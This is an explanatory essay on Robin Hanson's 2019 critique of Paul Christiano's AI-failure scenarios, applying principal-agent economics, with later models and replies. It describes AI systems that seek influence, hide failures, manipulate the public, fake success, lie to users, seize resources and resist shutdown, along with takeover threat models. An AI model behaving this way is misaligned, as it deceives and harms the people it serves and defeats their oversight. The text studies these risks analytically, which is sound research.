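# Robin Hanson's "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?" (2019) and the replies to it

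## The two AI disaster stories that Hanson compares

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on his blog Overcoming Bias on 10 April 2019. The post responds to *What failure looks like*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March. Christiano described how people could lose control of the future to AI without any single machine seizing power. Hanson took this to be a claim about agency, which economists use to mean relations in which one party acts on another's behalf. He objected that nothing in the large body of research on such relations supports it.

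In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania lists the post among seven main pieces on AI risk that Hanson wrote between 2009 and 2022. Several of the others are about an older disaster story, known as "foom", which Hanson described and answered at the start of the 2019 post.

### The foom story and Hanson's answer

In a "foom", one AI system suddenly improves itself so fast that it can take over the world. The best-known advocate of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who debated it with Hanson in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. As Hanson describes it, an AI so small and weak that few people have heard of it suddenly starts innovating very fast, and after one weekend it rules the world.

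Yudkowsky explains his reasons at length in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He argued that people improve their tools and their science, but their brains stay as evolution left them. An AI able to rewrite its own source code would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next. A weak program could not usefully redesign itself, but past some threshold the process would sustain itself and the AI's ability would rise sharply. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than a weekend. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it.

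Hanson later listed the story's assumptions in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). For the story to happen, the system has to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier one and works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It has to turn from a tool into something that acts generally on its own goals, and those goals have to change radically as it grows.

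Hanson countered this with research on economic growth. He wrote in the 2019 post that nearly all innovation has come in small steps spread over many industries and places. Humans did displace other species, which were bad at sharing innovations, but since then sharing has let most of the world gain from even the largest inventions. *Foom Debate, Again*, his 2013 post, gives a fuller version of the argument. Over the last few million years, the overall growth rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went in that time without such an effect, so he thought a machine's power to redesign its own mind was unlikely to produce a foom. The gains also spread more equally with each jump. He called this evidence a useful but weak guide, which seems right because it includes only three jumps.

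Hanson's favourite test case in the 2008 debate was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help in building better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could outpace the world by improving its own ability to improve, this one looked well placed to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that the group failed to pull ahead because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

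Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart baffling. He objected that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category nearly settles the argument, and said the only event he would compare with such an AI was the dawn of life. Hanson answered that categories thousands of researchers have tried out over decades deserve more trust than new ones. He made the same argument against Christiano eleven years later, using a different literature.

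By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any single project pulling ahead. But if they improve through a few deep insights into design, one team might keep those insights to itself. Hanson saw little evidence that many such insights would come close together. Even twenty of them, each doubling a system's power and together multiplying it about a million times, would in his view be nowhere near enough to take over the world. He still thought rapid change was possible, and read the historical trend as a reason to watch for a shift, sometime in the next century, to world growth two or three orders of magnitude faster.

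Yudkowsky objected at the time that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could hardly wipe out humanity without endangering those institutions. Christiano's essay describes roughly the world Yudkowsky had in mind, with many capable AI systems and people falling behind all of them.

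### Christiano's essay

Christiano wrote about what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. But he said in the comments under *What failure looks like* that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Part I of the essay is about proxies, the measurable targets that people use in place of what they want. Machine learning works largely by trial and error, which requires a score. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. It is harder to learn how to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano expected machine learning to help more with easily measured goals than with others, until powerful optimisation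 of the easily measured ones shapes society more than human intentions do.

In one of his examples, a police force that relies on AI aims to reduce complaints and raise citizens' reported sense of security. For a time those numbers track real safety. Eventually the easiest way to improve them is to hide the force's failures, suppress complaints and manipulate the public.

People would notice such things at first and respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the system grew more complex, repairs would become too hard for unaided human reasoning and require trial and error, which would again optimize for something measurable. States that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people would actually get richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano, who called this ending "going out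 with a whimper", thought there need not be a moment when everyone recognises the failure.

Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why AI should make this worse, given that human organisations already pursue what they can measure. Christiano answered that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques that try many things and repeat what works, or that choose whatever a model predicts will work. He granted that AI in general need not have this bias towards measurable goals. Part I therefore depends on a judgement about which methods will dominate, and its argument would be much weaker if AI became equally good at helping Bob think.

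Part II is about influence-seeking systems, Christiano's term for AI systems whose behaviour tends to expand their own power, whatever their task. He meant power in a broad sense, and when a Vox article explained "influence" as influence over people's opinions, he replied that control of the military was a central example.

Such systems could arise because training searches through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Once some of these policies involve a detailed understanding of the world, one that seeks influence will also score well, since good performance in training is a way to gain influence. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen. He was worried because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also thought that training might settle on roughly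 the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to score well, because training changes successful policies gradually.

Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove, because a test for good behaviour also rewards a system that only appears to behave well. In the early years they would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail in a striking way. Christiano's example was an automated law enforcement system that might abruptly start seizing resources and resist being shut down. Society might deal with each such case, but the danger would come once it depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then no longer gain by cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would set off the first failures, which would spread to other systems. Afterwards people would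 face powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he allowed for a quiet version in which military leaders one day give an order and find it ignored.

The correlated failure is the least detailed step in Christiano's essay. Richard Ngo, another commenter, pointed out that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police each other. He added that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once either, yet nobody thinks this likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because Christiano had not said what the failing systems would be doing or which shocks would be impossible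 to recover from.

### Where the stories differ

| | Foom | Christiano, Part I | Christiano, Part II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A weekend in Hanson's telling; up to two years for Yudkowsky | Gradual, with no clear turning point | Slow build-up, then sudden breakdown |
| AI systems involved | One | Very many | Many, failing together |
| How people lose control | One system outgrows all rivals | Pursuit of proxies outweighs human intentions | Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating once society cannot recover |
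| Research Hanson holds against it | Economic growth | Agency | Agency |

The difference in speed between the two stories is less clear than the table suggests. Christiano wrote in the essay that if AI progresses fast enough, he expects something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. In the comments, he told the researcher Carl Shulman that Part I might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following perhaps on the order of a year after things go wrong. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought the last chances to change course would come then.

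The number of systems matters more for Hanson's purposes. His growth argument addresses the scenario where one project outruns everyone else. It barely applies to a world where many firms and governments use AI and share its improvements, which is close to what he expected. To dispute Christiano, he needed research on the relationship between those who delegate tasks and those who carry them out.

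### Principals, agents and what goes wrong between them

In this research, a principal is a person or group that delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out, who may be a person, a firm or, here, an AI system. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, note that the principal's problem is close to the problem of AI alignment, since both are about getting agents to try to do what we want. In legal scholarship, Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI agents that already navigate the internet and perform tasks for their users.

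Suppose a woman hires an adviser to invest her savings. She is the principal and he is the agent. She pays him a fee large enough to make the job worthwhile. Some funds also pay him a commission, and he puts her money into one of those although a better fund was available. She cannot tell, because she hired him to judge funds for her. The commission is an agency rent, which is a gain beyond the pay needed to secure the agent's work that he can make because the principal does not see all that he knows and does. Her lower return is an agency failure, meaning that she gets less from delegating than a perfectly faithful agent would have delivered.

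Hanson pointed out that a client can lose even when her adviser gains nothing extra. If the adviser is honest but she can't check this, she may let him put her money only in a savings account.

Part I of Christiano's essay fits these terms easily. In the policing example, the citizens are the principals and the automated police force is their agent. The citizens see the number of complaints and the survey results, but not the records the force has hidden. A force that suppresses complaints meets its targets while providing less safety than the citizens wanted, which is an agency failure. If its good numbers bring it a larger budget or wider powers than an honest record would have, it also collects an agency rent.

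Christiano himself wrote that, over the short term, the forces that gradually take control away from humans would not look so different from corporate lobbying against the public interest, or from "principal-agent problems in human institutions". Hanson's long excerpt from the essay omits that sentence. Hanson applied the comparison to the whole scenario, not just the short term, and so read the essay as predicting agency rents and failures that grow with the abilities of AI until people would have been better off without it.

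## Hanson's argument and Christiano's answers

### The argument step by step

Hanson began *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* by setting aside what he described as a well-known concern, that AI systems might eventually control most of the world's capital and become richer and more influential than people. An AI system uses real resources, such as chips and electricity, so anyone who wants its help has to pay for those resources. Depending on how markets and property rights work, AI systems might save some of their pay and build up capital. Hanson said that Christiano feared something else.

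He then thought it plausible that as agents become more capable, agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. People who get twice as much done would lose about twice as much to agency failures, and their agents would collect about twice as much in agency rents. Suppose a perfectly faithful agent would deliver 100 to its principal and a real one delivers 80. If agents become ten times as productive, these figures rise to 1,000 and 800. The principal now loses 200 instead of 20, but is still ten times better off.

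Hanson thought that Christiano's scenario required losses to grow far faster than this. In the same example, the more productive agent leaves the principal worse off than before only if the loss exceeds 920 out of 1,000, so the share lost has to rise from 20% to more than 92%. More generally, if V is the value a faithful agent would deliver and L(V) is the loss, the principal gets V − L(V). If the loss is a fixed fraction of V, the principal always gains as V rises. The principal's return falls only where L′(V) > 1, so that each extra unit of value brings more than one extra unit of loss. For a catastrophe, L has to exceed V, so that the principal loses things it had before it delegated anything. Hanson knew of no support in the academic literature on agency for losses this large.

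Researchers have found many conditions that make agency relations harder. Hanson listed these:

- principals and other agents cannot see much of what the agent knows and does
- information about outcomes is noisy
- effort leads to results only unreliably
- principals and agents are impatient and averse to risk
- agents are more unique, and so harder to replace
- principals can threaten more extreme outcomes
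- agents can coordinate with each other more easily

He did not explain the item about threats. It looks backwards, because an employer who can impose harsher penalties can usually deter shirking more easily.

The list does not include greater intelligence. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson took to mean infinitely smart, yet their models typically produce modest rents and failures. He concluded that, "all else equal", smarter agents are not known to be more troublesome.

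The qualification matters because a smarter agent may be better at concealing its actions and coordinating with other agents, and Hanson lists both conditions. The police force in Christiano's essay hides its failures, and in Part II many AI systems stop cooperating at about the same time. But an AI system is easy to copy, so it may be less unique than a human expert. Intelligence could therefore make agency harder or easier without being a separate factor.

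Hanson's own example was a twelve-year-old who has a fortune or a kingdom and needs agents to manage it. He found it far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing a smarter agent, or when all the available agents become smarter. He found it even less obvious that the child does worst with the smartest possible agents, and he suspected the opposite. The example is well chosen because it includes the gap in understanding between principal and agent that most economic models leave out. But a child ruler usually has relatives, judges and rival nobles who are about as clever as the chief adviser and can monitor the adviser. People would have no such help against AI systems that outthink all of them, unless other AI systems provided it.

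Hanson accepted that the relation between people and AI might be special. He argued that those who think so bear the burden of showing it, given how much research exists on other agency relations (Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent"). When Carlier and Davidson wrote in 2020 that he believed this literature provides strong evidence against very high rents, Hanson objected that he had never said so and repeated his sentence about the burden of argument. His claim is quite modest, since a good reason to expect AI to be different would refute it, even if no existing paper on agency contained that reason.

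### The exchange under the post

Christiano replied in the comments and first disputed Hanson's account of his fear. He had written that people would lose any real ability to influence the course of society, and he did not think this was very different from AI systems accumulating capital until they control most of it. Hanson answered that Christiano's essay was clearly about agency failures, since it described machines that only seem to be helping. He added that the fear about relative wealth was very old, while Christiano had presented his own as newer. But Christiano had written in the essay that none of its concerns were novel.

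Christiano answered the central claim about smarter agents by arguing that intelligence works much like information. He thought most researchers in the area would expect a more intelligent agent to cause the same problems as a better-informed one, and would usually model differences in ability as differences in information. In many models of imperfect information, the principal could in theory deduce the missing fact. For example, a client might have every document about her savings and still be unable to tell whether her adviser chose well.

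Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency failures, such as what agents know about their own ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have much more of this information, and in human experience they do not seem to be worse agents. The distinction is sound, but it supports his argument less when the principal cannot judge the work. If an automated police force published records too complicated for any citizen to follow, citizens would know as little about its effort and honesty as if it had kept the records secret. A larger gap in intelligence would then produce the kind of ignorance that Hanson considered problematic. The resulting losses would not necessarily be enormous, and Christiano did not estimate them.

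Christiano also pointed out that the standard models make the principal infinitely smart too. He expected that adapting them to principals and agents with bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to reason and foresee, would show agency costs similar to those of unequal information. Hanson replied that some models already have a principal with bounded rationality and a perfectly rational agent, and that they show no huge additional rents. He asked Christiano for a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems. Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and found few on either side.

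Hanson and Christiano disagreed most about property rights. Christiano wrote that these are not very secure, and that research on agency can help estimate how much value people would lose to their agents but is little help in predicting what happens next. His main example was space, where property rights are very weak. He thought that if AI systems greatly outcompeted humans, humans would probably lose their influence over the stars even if human output grew. He had no strong view on how likely outright war was and did not think it mattered much to his scenario.

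Hanson answered that nobody has bothered to define property rights in space because almost nobody can use them yet. Once they become useful, "we will work harder to define and protect such rights". This assumes that people will still have a large say when the rules are written, which Christiano doubted. Hanson also could not see how research on agency failure could be unhelpful about its consequences. Carlier and Davidson sided with Christiano on this point. They gave the example of a worker who earns money by shirking, buys a gun with it and later shoots the employer. The shooting is clearly terrible for the employer, but it is not part of the agency rent, and a model of shirking would not predict it.

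Christiano answered the child ruler example by adding a second kingdom. He wrote that the child is worse off when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. The competition between the kingdoms and the internal organisation needed to keep up both become too complex for the child to understand, so the child has to defer to advisers more and more and gives up influence to them. Hanson asked for a model of this as well, in which two competitors both become worse off because the agents they can choose from get smarter.

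In a simple version, a kingdom with a smarter adviser defeats one without, so each ruler gains by hiring one whatever the other does. Both hire, so neither gains an advantage, but each now has to leave decisions to an adviser whose reasoning nobody at court can follow. If the advisers use this freedom for ends that the rulers would reject, both rulers may be worse off than if neither had hired. If the advisers are loyal enough, the rulers lose little and may gain from better government. The model shows how competition can force principals to accept an agency loss that they would otherwise refuse, but it has to assume that the loss is large.

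Carlier and Davidson made a similar point about AI. In a war, for example, a principal might gain on average by delegating to a dangerous AI system even though humanity as a whole loses. They suspected that economic models would show this if competition were strong enough. They also thought the subject belonged more to public economics, which deals with harm to third parties, than to agency theory.

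### Christiano's clarification in 2020

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. He thinks the problem is that agency rents make AI systems as a group better off. Humans used to be the only superpower, but AI would be a competitor that grows rich on those rents and might one day come into conflict with humans.

He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. AI would probably also increase people's absolute wealth. Without a war or a race for scarce resources, people would be worse off only relative to AI systems, or to other people who used AI effectively. Christiano still regarded this as a problem, because people "care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as their short-term wealth.

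On this account, the rents can be ordinary. Proxies and influence-seeking can both make AI systems' interests differ from people's, and imperfect monitoring lets the systems profit from the difference. The main loss comes later, when the systems use what they have gained. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the agency literature is compatible with AI systems gaining rents in this way but cannot show whether the later loss is plausible.

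They nevertheless thought Hanson's reading reasonable. The essay had not made clear to them that people would be better off in absolute terms even without conflict. Christiano had written that people would get richer "for a while", and that proxies would stop tracking what people care about. Some of his examples are also hard to reconcile with ordinary rents. He expected corporations to end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. He also expected investors to be surrounded by advisers who deceive them about what their money has achieved.

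The comparison with China also leaves a difficulty. Christiano had written in the essay that the AI-run economy would pursue easily measured goals, including looking prosperous. If so, rising measured wealth would be weak evidence that people's lives were getting better. But he had already stated his position on influence in his 2019 comment, where he wrote that people could lose out in space while their absolute output increased.

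### Absolute loss and relative influence

The exchange conflates two questions. One is whether delegating to AI will leave people with less than they would otherwise have had. The other is whether AI systems will gain so much more than people that people no longer decide what happens, even if they are richer than before.

Hanson's argument is strongest on absolute loss. If losses grow in proportion to value, more capable agents leave their principals better off, and the essay gives no clear reason why losses should overtake gains. The researcher Ben Garfinkel observed that since the industrial revolution people seem to have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This supports Hanson and is some evidence against Part I, but people could still understand and repair their proxies throughout that period, and Christiano worried that they would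 lose this ability.

The models themselves give Hanson less support. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that a perfectly rational principal can always decline to delegate, so in a standard model it never expects to do worse by hiring an agent than by keeping control. Economists who assume perfect rationality therefore cannot find a principal whom delegation ruins, and their failure to find one is weak evidence that delegation could not ruin people who misjudge what an AI system will do. Hanson can still ask for a positive argument that it will, and by 2020 Christiano was no longer relying on such an argument, apart from the possibility of conflict.

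Relative influence is different, because people could lose it even if agency rents grew only in proportion to the economy, as Hanson describes. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. AI systems collect 5 as agency rents and save all of it, while people receive the other 95 and save 4%, or 3.8. The AI systems would then own about 57% of each year's new capital, although their rents never exceeded 5% of output. People would get richer as the economy became more productive, but their share of its capital would still fall.

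The example assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain. Carlier and Davidson noted that people switch some systems off after each use, which would make it hard to carry rents forward. Hanson told them that most of the wealth AI generates could go to its owners, just as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. The AI systems would keep only their upkeep and any agency rents. Christiano agreed, and said that AI would get rich through agency rents. This undermines Hanson's first step, which separated the old worry about rich machines from a new one about agency. If owners collect the ordinary earnings, AI systems can grow rich only through agency rents. But Hanson is still right that systems that collect hardly any rents are unlikely to gain much influence this way.

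Hanson was less troubled than Christiano by a loss of relative influence. In an older post, *Prefer Law To Values*, which a commenter quoted, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their hosts to respect their property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with people, he expected people to live comfortably, though without a central role. The commenter suggested that Hanson worried mostly about a breakdown of property rights, while Christiano also wanted human values to have a central influence on the universe. Research on agency cannot settle that difference, because it is partly about what is worth having. Even Carlier and Davidson were not entirely sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than its total amount. They supposed that the share matters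 because resources are finite, so when one party gains influence, another loses it.

The comfortable retirement Hanson describes also depends on the law continuing to protect people who contribute little. A guest Robert Wiblin interviewed about the gradual loss of human power gave the example of kings, who could own everything and hold absolute power and still end up as figureheads with a very small share of the surplus. People who owned a vast machine economy on paper, but neither produced anything nor made the decisions, might likewise find that their property rights no longer counted in practice. The guest was not certain this would happen, since keeping people alive would cost very little.

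Kulveit and colleagues later developed the worry about influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that even small, steady improvements in AI could reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exert some of that influence by voting and choosing what to buy, but societies also serve human interests because they need people to work and think. That need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Losses in one area can worsen those in another, as when economic power shapes culture. Making each AI system behave as its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this, because an agent could serve its principal faithfully and still contribute to the outcome. Hanson's objection therefore does not apply to much of the argument.

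*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power, and says they share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption as this happens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that economic power may become much more concentrated, but expects some people to keep it. It argues that if people have much more money than AI systems, their demand will still shape culture even when AI produces most of it. Whether people keep that advantage depends partly on how much AI systems can gain in agency rents.

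## What economic models of agency show

Once economists specify what the agent can do and what the principal can see, they can calculate the agency rent exactly. A small calculation shows why Hanson expected losses to stay proportional to the value of the work, and which assumption that proportionality depends on.

### A worked example

The numbers below are only an illustration. They use a standard set-up, which *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) traces to a 1983 model by Sappington. The principal commits to a contract, the agent takes an action the principal cannot see, chance decides the outcome, and the principal pays based on that outcome. Both care only about their average gain, and pay cannot be negative.

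Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it does not. Effort costs the agent 10. The principal offers a bonus b for success, and the agent makes the effort only if 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so the bonus must be at least 25. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, of which 10 covers the cost of effort and 10 is an agency rent. The principal keeps 60 on average. A perfectly faithful agent would have worked for 10 and left the principal 70, so the agency failure is also 10.

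If the value of success and the cost of effort both double, the bonus rises to 50, the rent to 20 and the principal's return to 120. This is the proportional growth that Hanson described, but it depends on the cost of effort rising with the value of success. In general, if the chance of success is p with effort and q without it, and effort costs c, the rent is qc/(p − q). The value of success does not appear in this formula, so doubling it alone would leave the rent at 10.

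The same formula gives very large rents when q is close to p, because success is then almost no evidence of effort, but the principal does not have to pay them. Suppose the project has a 0.6 chance of success even without effort. The bonus would have to be 50, so expected pay would be 40 and the principal would keep only 40. He does better to pay nothing and let the agent shirk, which leaves him with 60.

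Rohin Shah's objection to Hanson rests on this reasoning. However hard the agent is to monitor, the model cannot produce a ruined principal.

In a variant of the first case, the agent can also fake a success, at no cost to itself, in a way that destroys 500 of the principal's wealth. The principal does not know this is possible, so he offers the bonus of 25 as before. The agent expects to gain 10 from working, 10 from shirking and 25 from faking, so it fakes the success and the principal loses 525.

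| Case | What the principal pays for success | Principal's expected return | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Stakes and effort cost doubled | 50 | 120 | 20 |
| Success likelier without effort (0.6) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| First case with a hidden harmful action | 25 | −525 | 25 |

The 500 doesn't affect what the agent gains, so the model no longer limits the loss, which could just as well be five million. A principal who knew about the action would offer no bonus, so the agent would have no reason to fake anything and the principal would keep 40. The agent was perfectly rational in all four cases. The disaster happens because it knows about an action that the principal has never considered.

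### The search for models with a weaker principal

In late 2019, Hanson answered comments on a LessWrong post about an interview he had given. He had told Christiano that some models already pair a boundedly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and one commenter asked which models he meant.

Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The commenter said he wanted specific models and had already looked through Google Scholar and the five review papers cited in Hanson's original post without finding any. Hanson then sent a search that included "bounded rationality" and links to three papers. According to the commenter, none of the three had the combination Hanson had described, because each either paired a boundedly rational agent with a perfectly rational principal or limited the rationality of both equally.

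Other readers had no more success. One suggested a paper on delegation with limited awareness, which is relevant if an agent who knows more facts counts as more capable. He had also found models in which the principal and the agent start from different beliefs, but in those models the agent is usually the one who is wrong. Another reader said the claim of modest losses seemed crazy in the extreme case of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, though he agreed this case was not very likely.

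Hanson had offered these models as evidence that a gap in rationality does little harm, so the missing references weaken his reply to Christiano. But the lack of references does not show that the gap does great harm.

### Carlier and Davidson's survey

Carlier and Davidson published their survey of the agency literature in February 2020. They searched for relevant papers, consulted several contract theorists and discussed the question with Hanson and Christiano. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and in one of these either party can be the less rational one. A reader who recommended the survey on LessWrong pointed out that much of its conclusion rests on not finding papers, yet it barely describes the search. The criticism is fair, but the commenter who questioned Hanson had independently reached much the same result.

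Economists have had little reason to write papers about principals with bounded rationality. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that economists can certainly model such a principal, but that most questions they ask call for a limited agent instead. A typical study looks at how a firm exploits the mistakes of an individual who deals with it. A review of behavioural contract theory, which applies psychology to contracts, also found that researchers almost always model the agent as psychologically limited and the principal as fully rational.

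The other main difficulty Carlier and Davidson raised was that the models' results depend heavily on assumptions. According to a contract theory textbook they quoted, the basic model yields very few general results about the best contract. In the worked example, too, raising one probability from 0.4 to 0.6 was enough to eliminate a bonus of 25. Carlier and Davidson concluded that nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI agency rents will be. Complex tasks that are hard to monitor tend to raise rents, while competition between agents tends to lower them.

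Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents will inevitably earn some rents. Wei Dai objected that agents who compete for a job should bid down their pay until no rent remains, and mentioned a standard model with imperfect monitoring in which the agent earns none. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could", but still thought that rents would disappear entirely only under something close to perfect competition.

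Wei Dai was right that rents are not inevitable, but competition does not always remove them. In the worked example, a rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 20. Once it had the job, it would gain 8 by shirking and only 6 by working, so the principal would be foolish to accept. For competition to remove the rent, agents would have to pay for the job in advance, and the rule that pay cannot be negative prevents this. Competition can still help the principal find an agent that needs less pay to make effort worthwhile.

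### Unawareness and the foom story

Carlier and Davidson also asked whether the agency literature counts against the foom story, although Hanson had not used it for that purpose. In that story, people give a powerful system a goal, and it reaches the goal in a way they never thought of. Carlier and Davidson cited an example from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

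Economists would call this unawareness, meaning that the principal does not know that some action is open to the agent. Nearly all agency models give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions, so they assume this danger away and cannot be evidence that it is small.

Carlier and Davidson put a similar example to Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist. He replied that it is easy to write down a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action would also achieve it. The principal could then pay the agent to kill everyone. Garrett suspected that economists give little attention to this kind of unawareness because the conclusion follows so directly. He warned against taking the literature to mean that such outcomes cannot happen.

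For the same reason, Carlier and Davidson doubted that more models of unawareness would help. The results of these models follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the agent can do without the principal knowing it is possible, and nobody knows what a superintelligent system could do. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks that simple terms in a system's objective would easily rule out harmful actions. If he built such a system, he could not use any agency model to check whether those terms covered every harmful action.

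Hanson disagreed. He restated his point about the burden of argument and wrote that thousands of critics have dismissed economic theory because its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them, a complaint that applies to any theory in any field. He also argued that unawareness is common in real agency relations, so economists would have good reason to add it if models without it failed to explain a large part of real agency problems. In his view, people who worry about AI should either explain why unawareness would be so different with AI or build the models themselves. When one of the survey's authors replied that such models teach little because their conclusions follow so directly, Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand.

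Hanson is right to dismiss the general complaint about simple models, which can be useful. But the objection about unawareness is more specific. It concerns the one assumption that is false in the foom story, and changing that assumption in the worked example turned a gain of 60 into a loss of 525. Hanson's argument from experience is better. People have always delegated to agents who knew of actions that they themselves had not thought of, and most of those people were not ruined. The survey's author conceded that the foom story requires unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the story. He added that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce such unawareness.

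Economists have continued to study unawareness. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) cites work from 2020 on buying goods when nobody can foresee every contingency, and from 2021 on delegation under the same conditions. This supports Hanson's view that unawareness is a normal subject for economics, but not his view that the losses are modest.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that findings about ordinary agency relations do not transfer easily to AI, but that new models might still help to estimate AI systems' rents. Ben Garfinkel, whose comments they had drawn on, later wrote that this conclusion had largely persuaded him, though he thought the question needed more work. His agreement is notable because he had also doubted Part I of Christiano's essay.

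### Later models in which the principal can limit the loss

Hanson asked Christiano for concrete examples. Several models published since then include a principal who is weaker than the agent, and in some of them the losses are modest.

In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) studied a manager for whom attention has a cost. The more closely wages depend on the employee's output, the more attention the manager needs. They used machine learning to find the best wages. As the cost of attention rose, wages depended less on output and the manager's profit fell towards, but not below, the profit from paying no wages. The employee sometimes gained from the manager's inattention.

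Two results from Mu and colleagues favour Hanson. Profit fell faster when the employee was prone to poor choices of effort, so in this respect the inattentive manager was better off with a more rational employee. In a version with four employees and repeated rounds, the manager's inattention to effort made them work harder almost for free, because each tried to appear more able. But Mu and colleagues limited only the manager's attention. The manager still knew what the employees could do and could always choose to pay nothing, so the model's design set a lower limit on profit.

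In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) allowed a much larger gap. Their AI system has all the relevant information about which patients need a treatment, and its goal is either to help its user or to do as much harm as possible. The user does not know which goal it has. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient correctly, −1 for treating one wrongly, and 0 for not treating.

Suppose that 40% of patients need the treatment. The user gives the system a fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the user gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the system instead reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known figure of 40%, so the user cannot detect the lie. He treats the larger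 group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient, whereas without the system he would have treated nobody and lost nothing.

The user can limit this loss by restricting what the system may influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. A user who worries enough about the worst case gives the system no information. Even an all-knowing and hostile agent therefore does limited damage, but only because the user can work out in advance how much harm a lie could do.

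*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) contains a related result about when a person should delegate to a better-informed AI system. Delegating every decision makes sense only if their values are almost the same. Delegating particular kinds of decision can still be worthwhile when their values differ moderately, if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that the person cannot.

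### Later models in which the loss is very large

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that delegation can leave a principal worse off without limit. In their model, the principal cares about several features of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the features depend on the same limited resources, and the robot keeps improving the ones in its objective for as long as it can.

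They showed that the person's loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad. This holds if features contribute separately to both value and resource use, each extra unit of a feature adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before, and the resources needed for another unit never fall towards zero. Second, at least one feature missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.

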